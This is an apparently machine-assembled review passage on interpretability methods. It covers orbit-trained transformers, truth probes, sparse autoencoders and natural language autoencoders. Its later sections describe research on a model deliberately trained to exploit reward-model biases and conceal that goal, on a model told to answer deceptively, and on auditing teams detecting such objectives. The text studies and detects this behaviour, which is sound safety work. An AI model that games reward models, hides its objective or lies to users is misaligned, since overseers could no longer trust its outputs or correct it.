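Retraining changed the deeper layers most. In the neurons whose weights had changed most, the strongest correlations with a planet's speed and its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow retraining data, in which every star had the same mass.

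These results show that a network can fail Vafa and colleagues' force test even when a linear probe can decode the force from it. They don't show that retraining alone caused the failure, because the probe learned from more varied data than the retrained network did. But narrow data can't explain the failure in Vafa and colleagues' second force experiment, where the stars had different masses. Longer retraining also didn't steadily worsen the results on Othello, where the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.78 to 0.71 between 10 and 500 steps but its D-IB rose from 0.59 to 0.63.

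Internò and colleagues also claim to have recovered the inverse-square law from the unchanged network. Their best formula for the probe's output is 0.1/r² plus a term made of sines, and the first term contains neither body's mass. Another formula from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), would make gravity stronger with distance. On Venus, the probe's correlation was only about 0.4. The force can clearly be decoded on most of the test data, but the evidence that the network encodes Newton's formula is weak.

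### Newton's method or Kepler's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined whether the failure comes from how the network receives positions. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on these vectors recovered 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates. In the recovered coordinates, points on a circular orbit formed scattered clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't calculate gravity without accurate distances. But the network's precise predictions suggest that its later layers recover positions more accurately than this probe did.

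They then trained new transformers on coordinates written as ordinary numbers, adding noise to the earlier positions so the networks would learn to tolerate small errors. All the planets orbited the same fixed sun. The researchers varied how many past positions the networks could use and fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
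|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a network with a short context uses Newton's method and one with a long context uses Kepler's. The longer context also gave more accurate predictions.

The result for the force has a simpler explanation. If Δt is the time between positions, the force on a planet of mass 1 is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

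On a circular orbit with radius 1 and GM = 1, where M is the sun's mass, a planet's horizontal coordinates at three times 0.2 units apart could be 1.0000, 0.9801 and 0.9211. The formula then gives −0.98, which matches the true horizontal force at the middle point. The formula is only a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe can read the force from any activation that contains the two latest positions and an accurate prediction of the next, however the network made that prediction. The result for the ellipse is harder to explain this way, because no weighted sum of a few positions gives the length of an ellipse.

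In a blog post about this work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several models of the world can fit the same data equally well. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations. Training on more varied systems could favour Newton's method, since continuing an ellipse doesn't work when several bodies pull on one another chaotically.

Changing the training objective can also make forces easier to learn. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar transformers on orbits and then trained them further with only 25 known forces per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions by cosine similarity to the true directions, where 1 is perfect. A plain transformer averaged 0.34. A version trained to predict positions relative to the star, and how its own activations would change as the planet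 moved, averaged 0.54, although its original training had included no forces or masses. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without retraining, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41.

The improvement is based on one training run of each version and concerns only the direction of the force. Gravity always points towards the star, so a network can get the direction right without having learned how the force depends on distance or mass. The version with the most accurate force directions also wasn't the best at predicting orbits, as another version's squared error was less than half as large.

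### Behaviour and activations

Unlike the results of linear probes in Othello, the result of an inductive bias probe doesn't depend on how researchers label the state, because the probe compares inputs only by whether they lead to the same state. It also tests whether the network relies on that state when it learns something new, which researchers can't tell from its unchanged activations.

Reading activations can reveal information that retraining overwrites or never uses, and it can locate that information in a particular layer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, therefore define a world model by a network's internal states instead of its behaviour. They point out that a look-up table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly without containing any model of the game. Their definition requires that a simple function can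 recover the state from the activations but that no equally simple function can recover it from the input. The force in Internò and colleagues' experiment comes close to meeting this standard, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.45.

None of these studies changed the force encoded in a network to see whether the predicted orbit changed. Researchers could double the encoded force in a layer before the network has worked out the next position. If the network uses Newton's method, the planet's predicted path should then bend more sharply towards the star, by an amount the researchers can calculate in advance.

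## Truth probes and what else they pick up

A program can calculate the correct label for every input about planetary orbits or board games, but no program can do this for truth in general. Researchers have still looked for a signal inside language models that shows whether a statement is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue that such a signal would be useful because a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may make errors that the raters can't detect. They argue that larger models alone won't fix this, because the errors come from what training rewards, not from a lack of ability.

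A high score from a truth probe is hard to interpret, because many other properties can match the labels. True and false statements may differ in their wording, how likely the text is, whether they contain "not", or the answer the model is about to give. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and its log probability under LLaMA-2-70B. It was 0.85 for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and −0.63 for the same statements with "not" added, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

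### Searching without labels

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researcher turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and records the model's activation for each. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second makes it harder for the probe to rely on the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises the average of

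L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so CCS can divide the questions into two groups but can't tell which group should get "yes". For their tests, Burns and colleagues picked whichever assignment was more accurate.

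Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

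### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss is not specific to truth. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question mentions an animal, there is a probe with zero loss. This probe gives the probabilities 1 and 0 to every pair in one group, and 0 and 1 to every pair in the other. The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also tested which properties CCS finds in practice.

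Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than chance on the reviews, but many of its probes identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text, so the result need not mean that the model represents what Alice believes.

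In a third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. Its examples showed her sorting texts by topic and always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

CCS also made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores logical consistency. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next may not be knowledge. Burns had suggested that few features would behave like truth, so researchers could check them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits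 from tracking what different people and groups believe. Any coherent set of beliefs satisfies the same logical conditions, so adding more conditions to the loss would not solve this problem.

### Transfer between kinds of statement

Marks and Tegmark used labels, but they tested their probes on different kinds of statement from those used in training. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or reversed versions. Their preferred probe direction is the difference between two averages:

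θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear classifier, can tilt the probe's direction to avoid interference from other features. This may improve the probe's predictions but move its direction away from the one the model uses, as happened with the least-squares probes for birth years.

Probes trained on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish translations as true or false, in the versions of LLaMA-2 with 13 billion and 70 billion weights. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to tell whether nonfactual text ended in the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. This probe did well on datasets where likely statements were true, but worse than chance on some where likely statements were mostly false. The truth probes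 were therefore detecting more than likelihood.

Transfer sometimes failed badly. A probe trained only on statements without "not" could do worse than chance on their negations. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions, one for truth in general (g) and one whose meaning reverses under negation (r). After centring, a statement's activation is roughly

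a = τg + τπr

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π is +1 without a negation and −1 with one. The difference between true and false statements is 2(g + r) without negation and 2(g − r) with it. A probe trained only on the first kind points along g + r. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false is

(g + r) · 2(g − r) = 2(|g|² − |r|²)

If r is longer than g, the gap is negative and the probe calls most true negations false. By training on both affirmative and negated statements, researchers can separate the two directions and keep only g. r may reflect what Marks and Tegmark call close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated both in the true statement that Paris is in France and in the false statement that it is not.

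Bürger and colleagues also tested their probe on 52 scenarios in which the model itself had lied, and it classified about 94 percent of them correctly. A forum summary of the work, *Truth is universal*, gives 79 percent for logistic regression and 73 percent for CCS on such scenarios. In a reply on the forum, Bürger acknowledges that g could still be a combination of other features and that only tests on many more kinds of text could make this unlikely.

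In later work, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that the variety of the training data helped transfer more than its volume did. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for factual truth fail to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and vice versa. But training on all the domains together produced a direction that worked across them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report further limits on how universal these directions are in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

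### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their directions affect the model's answers. They had LLaMA-2 label Spanish translations "TRUE" or "FALSE" and added a probe's direction to its activations on the false ones. In the table, 0 means this had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false translations "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones.

| Training data for the direction | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of averages, 13B | Difference of averages, 70B |
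|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Number comparisons, both ways | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The difference of averages worked much better than logistic regression on the smaller model, although both kinds of probe had similar accuracy on these translations. But the direction for likely text also had a strong effect. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish translations, so the experiment can't establish which one the model was using. Repeating it on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would help separate the two.

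### What the wording gives away

Garg used text classifiers like those for place names to check how much of the truth probes' accuracy could come from wording alone. Most of these classifiers did little better than chance when trained and tested on the same dataset, but those for the two datasets of number comparisons were right 99 and 97 percent of the time. A statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is true for most numbers that could come next. A high score from a probe trained and tested on either of these two datasets is therefore almost no evidence about the model.

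The classifiers did much worse when Garg tested them on a different dataset from the one used in training.

| Training data | Test data | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, both ways | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

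In the first row, the probes achieve 94 percent of the possible improvement over the floor. The second row is better evidence that the probes detect truth, because a probe that tracked likelihood would get most negated translations wrong. So neither wording nor likelihood explains the probes' success there.

The last row shows the opposite. A classifier that has learned to call statements true when the first number is large gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The probe on the 13-billion-weight model made almost the same mistakes, so it had probably learned something about the numbers whose relationship to truth also reverses for "smaller than" statements.

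Garg applied the same check to probes for the characteristics of a model's user. Chen and colleagues had trained these in 2024 on Llama-2-Chat's activations during conversations, and took the probes' accuracy as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user.

| Attribute | Wording alone | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 97% | 96% |
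| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% |

Language models wrote the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, and the users' wording revealed it. Some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the text. When Garg trained the wording classifiers on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, their accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent for the three attributes with suitable data. These results don't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a representation of its users. To test for one, researchers would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

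### Features that affect the probe but not the answer

A truth direction may combine features that the model uses with others that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively, then separated the two kinds of feature. They computed Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each one aligned with the truth direction and by how much a small change in it would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only about 12 percent of the top features were on both lists.

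Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13 percent of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27 percent. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked near the top of only the probe's list changed about 6 percent, and removing random sets of the same size changed about 1 percent. The probe-only features affected the probe's reading more than the shared features did. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18 percent of answers, so the direction does affect the model, but the features most closely aligned with it explain this effect poorly.

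Alignment ignores how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both alignment and activity, removing them changed 17.6 percent of answers. Information from the probe was therefore useful once they combined it with how active the features were when the model ran.

Removing shared features did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The features seem to carry information about the statements themselves, not just a preference for the word "True". The model had originally answered "True" to 89 percent of the statements, and most of those answers were wrong, but the published totals imply that at least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" were on true statements. This evidence comes from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

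### When a probe beats the model's answer

A probe sometimes gives the right answer when the model gives the wrong one, which can look like hidden knowledge. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where the right answer gets lost. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. The model answered "YES" for all 1,200 conclusions, although only half were valid and the rest contained a single error, such as an added negation.

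To choose between the two answers, the model compares their scores. The difference is the margin:

m = score("YES") − score("NO")

The model outputs "YES" when the margin m is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4 and 3.5, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.5 and 2. The model outputs "YES" for all four, even though the margins rank both valid conclusions above both invalid ones. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3 would make every answer correct.

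This is close to what Villuri and colleagues found. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. A threshold of about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent on kinds of logical problem that they had not used to choose the threshold. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one.

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
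| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50% | 93% | 85% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| Ranking by margin | 88.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Ranking by probe | 96.4% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

In the smallest model, the probe's ranking was 46 points above chance, and the margin alone accounted for 39 of those points. Most of the apparent hidden knowledge had therefore reached the model's output scores, but the final threshold discarded it. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about 81 percent, nearly the same effect as adjusting the threshold. The largest model's problem was instead that 113 of its answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

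Burns and colleagues had made a similar correction when they compared CCS with the models' own answers. Without it, CCS would have led by more than eight points instead of four.

A small gap between the probe and the margin remained even in the largest model, but some of the probe's success came from the conclusions alone. A probe on the smallest model still ranked conclusions correctly 82 percent of the time without the premises, perhaps because many of the false ones sounded implausible. The premises mattered far more when the false conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped: the probe then scored 92 percent with the premises and 59 percent without them.

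Villuri and colleagues then designed a task without such clues. The model read a list of moves on a grid and had to judge whether a stated final position was right. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the model couldn't judge an answer from the position alone. For paths of two or three moves, the probe ranked answers correctly 70 percent of the time and the margin 59 percent. For longer paths, both were close to chance, so there was little hidden knowledge to find.

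Results are harder to interpret in the usual experiment, where a model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether that answer is correct. In one test with the 4-billion-weight model, a ranking based on ten visible properties of the answer, such as its length and format, placed correct answers above incorrect ones 95 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the probe. The models' wrong answers were often fragments, which anyone could recognise without looking inside the model.

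### Making the rival properties disagree

These experiments suggest a procedure that works for other probes too. Researchers list the other properties that could produce the same labels as the one they want to find, and build data on which the labels for each would differ from those for the target property. Five statements are enough to distinguish truth from several such properties.

| Statement | True | Likely text | Contains "not" | Widely believed |
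|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bats are blind | no | yes | no | yes |

A probe tested only on statements like the first two could be detecting truth, likelihood or common belief. The two negated statements separate truth from likelihood, because a probe for likelihood gets both wrong. Only the statement about bats separates truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their results can't distinguish truth from common belief, because they used uncontroversial statements.

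Testing for some of the other things a probe might detect requires changing the prompt instead. Telling a model to lie separates the truth of a statement from the answer the model is about to give. Under this instruction, Tiwari and colleagues' probe still ranked true statements above false ones 98 percent of the time, while the model answered "True" to nearly everything. Giving Alice, a character in the prompt, a mistaken opinion separates the truth from what she believes, and CCS failed that test.

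The hardest alternative to rule out is that a probe detects what most people believe rather than what is true. To find out whether a probe can correct human mistakes, researchers have to test it on statements that most people get wrong, but they can label those statements only after someone has discovered the mistake.

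## Finding a hidden training objective without labels

Researchers must name a property before they can probe for it, but people who check a language model before its release may not know what is wrong with it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked teams of researchers to find it.

The goal was to exploit reward models. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers train language models to earn high scores from it. Because reward models make mistakes, a language model can score well with answers that people wouldn't want. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku acquired this goal. The first stage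 of training included invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford study, which supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share, from a preference for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues found that the model also acted on biases its training had never rewarded. We would expect this if the model had learned the rule "do whatever reward models favour" rather than 47 separate habits.

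Four teams investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the goal.

This result doesn't show how much the autoencoders added, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. The autoencoder may have mainly been a complicated way to search the training data.

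### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write the standard version as

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Here x is the activation, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is that feature's direction, which has length 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, the directions and the constants b and c to minimise the average of

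‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term measures how badly the features rebuild the activation. The second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to represent each activation with few of them. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Neither term rewards features that make sense to people.

The penalty also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose a network encodes two discs on a game board along two directions at right angles, so that its activation is (1, 1) when both discs are present. An autoencoder with one feature for each disc rebuilds this activation perfectly with strengths of 1 and 1, at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for the pair, pointing along the diagonal, also rebuilds it perfectly, with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room for all three features, the penalty is lowest when the autoencoder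 uses the pair feature for boards with both discs and the single features otherwise. The feature for the first disc will then be inactive on many boards that contain that disc.

### Board games as an answer key

In most networks, nobody knows which features an autoencoder ought to find, but in networks trained on board games, some are known, such as the state of each square. In an early test on a network trained on Othello, a researcher found single features for only 9 of the 180 square states that linear probes could decode, and later changes to the training raised this to 33. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* points out that the test looked for single features that detect a state accurately and also respond nearly every time it occurs. A feature for one disc would fail this test if features for pairs of discs often responded instead.

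Karvonen and colleagues therefore used two scores, both based on

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of detections that are correct and R is the share of real cases detected. A feature that is always right but responds on only 35 percent of the boards containing a disc scores 0.52. The first score, coverage, takes the best single feature for each piece on each square and averages their F₁ scores. The second, reconstruction, combines features. On 1,000 games with known boards, the researchers looked for features that were right at least 95 percent of the time when active. On another 1,000 games, they counted a piece as present whenever any of its features was active. The table gives the best results for each method.

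| Method | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder on a trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The autoencoders captured most of the board, but usually not with one feature per piece. The comparison with random networks shows that this information came from what the trained networks had learned. Linear probes still did better, so the autoencoders missed some information. The researchers also needed labelled boards to work out what each feature meant, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no equivalent labels.

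*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to autoencoders. It concludes that they reveal features built from several parts of an Othello position more reliably than linear probes do, because linear probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification. This is compatible with the scores above, since features for combinations of discs would lower coverage but could still describe the network well.

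### Good labels for random networks

Without an answer key, researchers usually have a language model describe each feature from passages that activate it, as Patel and colleagues did for attribution graphs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to score such a description:

- **Simulation:** a language model uses the description to predict the feature's strength at each token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths.
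- **Detection:** the model picks out the passages that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens really activate the feature.

All three measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active, but not what the feature does in the network. To test whether a good score shows that the network has learned something, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes, using both trained and random versions of each model. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably better.

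A random network can produce features with accurate labels because its input already has structure. The word "dog" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and random layers preserve enough of that list for an autoencoder to find a feature that responds to it. The label "the word 'dog'" then predicts the feature's activity well. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random list of numbers, and the labels' scores fell almost to chance.

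A further measurement did separate the trained networks from the random ones. If p is the share of a feature's total activity that falls on a particular token, the feature's entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random networks, it generally stayed lower, with features that responded to one or a few tokens. But entropy can't replace the label scores, because a feature that responded to unrelated tokens at random would also have high entropy.

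The board scores were much better than label scores at exposing random networks, because a feature for a single move gives little information about which discs have since changed colour, whereas a feature for a single word still gets a good label.

### Autoencoders against ordinary probes

Another way to judge features is to see whether they help with a task researchers already know how to score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They recorded activations from Gemma-2-9B and selected the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average strengths differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They then trained a probe on those features and compared it with five kinds of probe trained directly on the activations.

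One study tested whether autoencoder probes help someone who already has ordinary probes. For each of 113 datasets, it chose the best method on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance. They also didn't help when training examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other, and they did no better than a standard probe when some of the labels were wrong.

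An earlier study took each autoencoder feature's highest value across all tokens in a text and found that autoencoder features had a small advantage. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary probes that used only the last token on 19.6 percent of datasets. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, the share fell to 8.7 percent.

The features had readable labels, which helped explain some failures. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences, ranking a sentence with the phrase above one without it 99 percent of the time. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, this fell to 64 percent, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Another feature separated text by ChatGPT from human text fairly well, but it responded mostly to punctuation. In that dataset, text by ChatGPT was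 more likely to end with a full stop, and human text with a space. The researchers found the same flaw with an ordinary probe by running it on other text and looking at which tokens it scored highest.

Autoencoder features can also respond reliably without reliably affecting the model's answer. Munigety found that when the prompts changed, name features in GPT-2 small often responded as before, but intervening on them had much less effect on the answer. The fifteen name features accounted for only 31 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7 percent for the full autoencoder.

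These results are good evidence against using autoencoders when labels are available. They are weaker evidence about hidden goals, because all 113 datasets had labels. An auditor could use an autoencoder to get a first idea of what to look for, then train an ordinary probe to test it.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many places that some matched by chance, and they had left out the usual correction for this.

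*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of neural networks have similar problems, since probes, autoencoders and even interventions can produce convincing explanations of random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first decides which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed and how to measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

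L(e) = E[D(q, Sₑ(q))]

where q is the network's true answer to a question, Sₑ(q) is the answer the explanation predicts, D measures the difference, and E is the average over the questions.

If several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, the evidence isn't enough to choose between them. For the ice network, an explanation based on shine and one based on coats both have zero error if the questions cover only photographs where shine and coats occur together. Adding questions about interventions separates the two explanations, but adding more photographs of the same kind would not.

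The paper also recommends comparing every result with what the same method finds in networks that lack the proposed mechanism. With B random networks, a standard test gives

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With twenty random networks, the p-value can be as low as 1/21, or just under 0.05. Instead of random networks, researchers can also use shuffled labels for comparison, much as in a control task, or a partly trained copy of the network to see whether the result depends on later training.

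Passing such a test doesn't make an explanation unique. The paper cites earlier work in which many incompatible circuits remained even after researchers kept only those that were accurate and as small as possible. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. The search for a hidden goal is exploratory until someone proposes a goal, which then needs its own test.

### Can people read single neurons after all?

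Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs the concepts into overlapping directions. In autumn 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire argued that this view was mistaken and that people can study most neurons directly.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. On each run, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in its mixture-of-experts layers to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent, so most of a neuron's influence seems to come from its strongest responses. They then grouped those responses by how the neuron interacted with other parts of the network. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered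 far more than the others.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In another test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that replacing those activations could repair.

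In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of strong neuron responses in another model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. By contrast, in a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

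According to Cammarata, a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think its responses were unrelated. In a well-known image network from the early research, the last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the design made at least 99 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing the network's size or training data.

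This is a serious challenge to the case for autoencoders, but the evidence has limits. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a loose label such as "ships" would distinguish passages about the *Titanic* from most other text. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak responses are included. Including weak responses adds related subjects, such as other sea voyages for a *Titanic* neuron. Despite the small rise in average loss, weak activations could still matter a lot for a goal that affects only a few kinds of request.

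### Describing an activation in sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take a different approach, in which the dictionary of features gives way to ordinary language. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser takes one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to produce the original activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes this as a round trip. If V is the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and h the activation, training minimises

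L = E‖h − R(z)‖², with z written by V from h

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to reduce the reconstruction error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to better reconstructions.

Nothing in the formula requires readable text. The researchers therefore begin by training both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to this style. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

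FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. The initial training gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished versions reach 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 percent of what one would get by guessing the average activation every time.

The two parts could have developed a private code that only the reconstructor could decode. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. None of these changes lowered the FVE much, so the reconstructor probably relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

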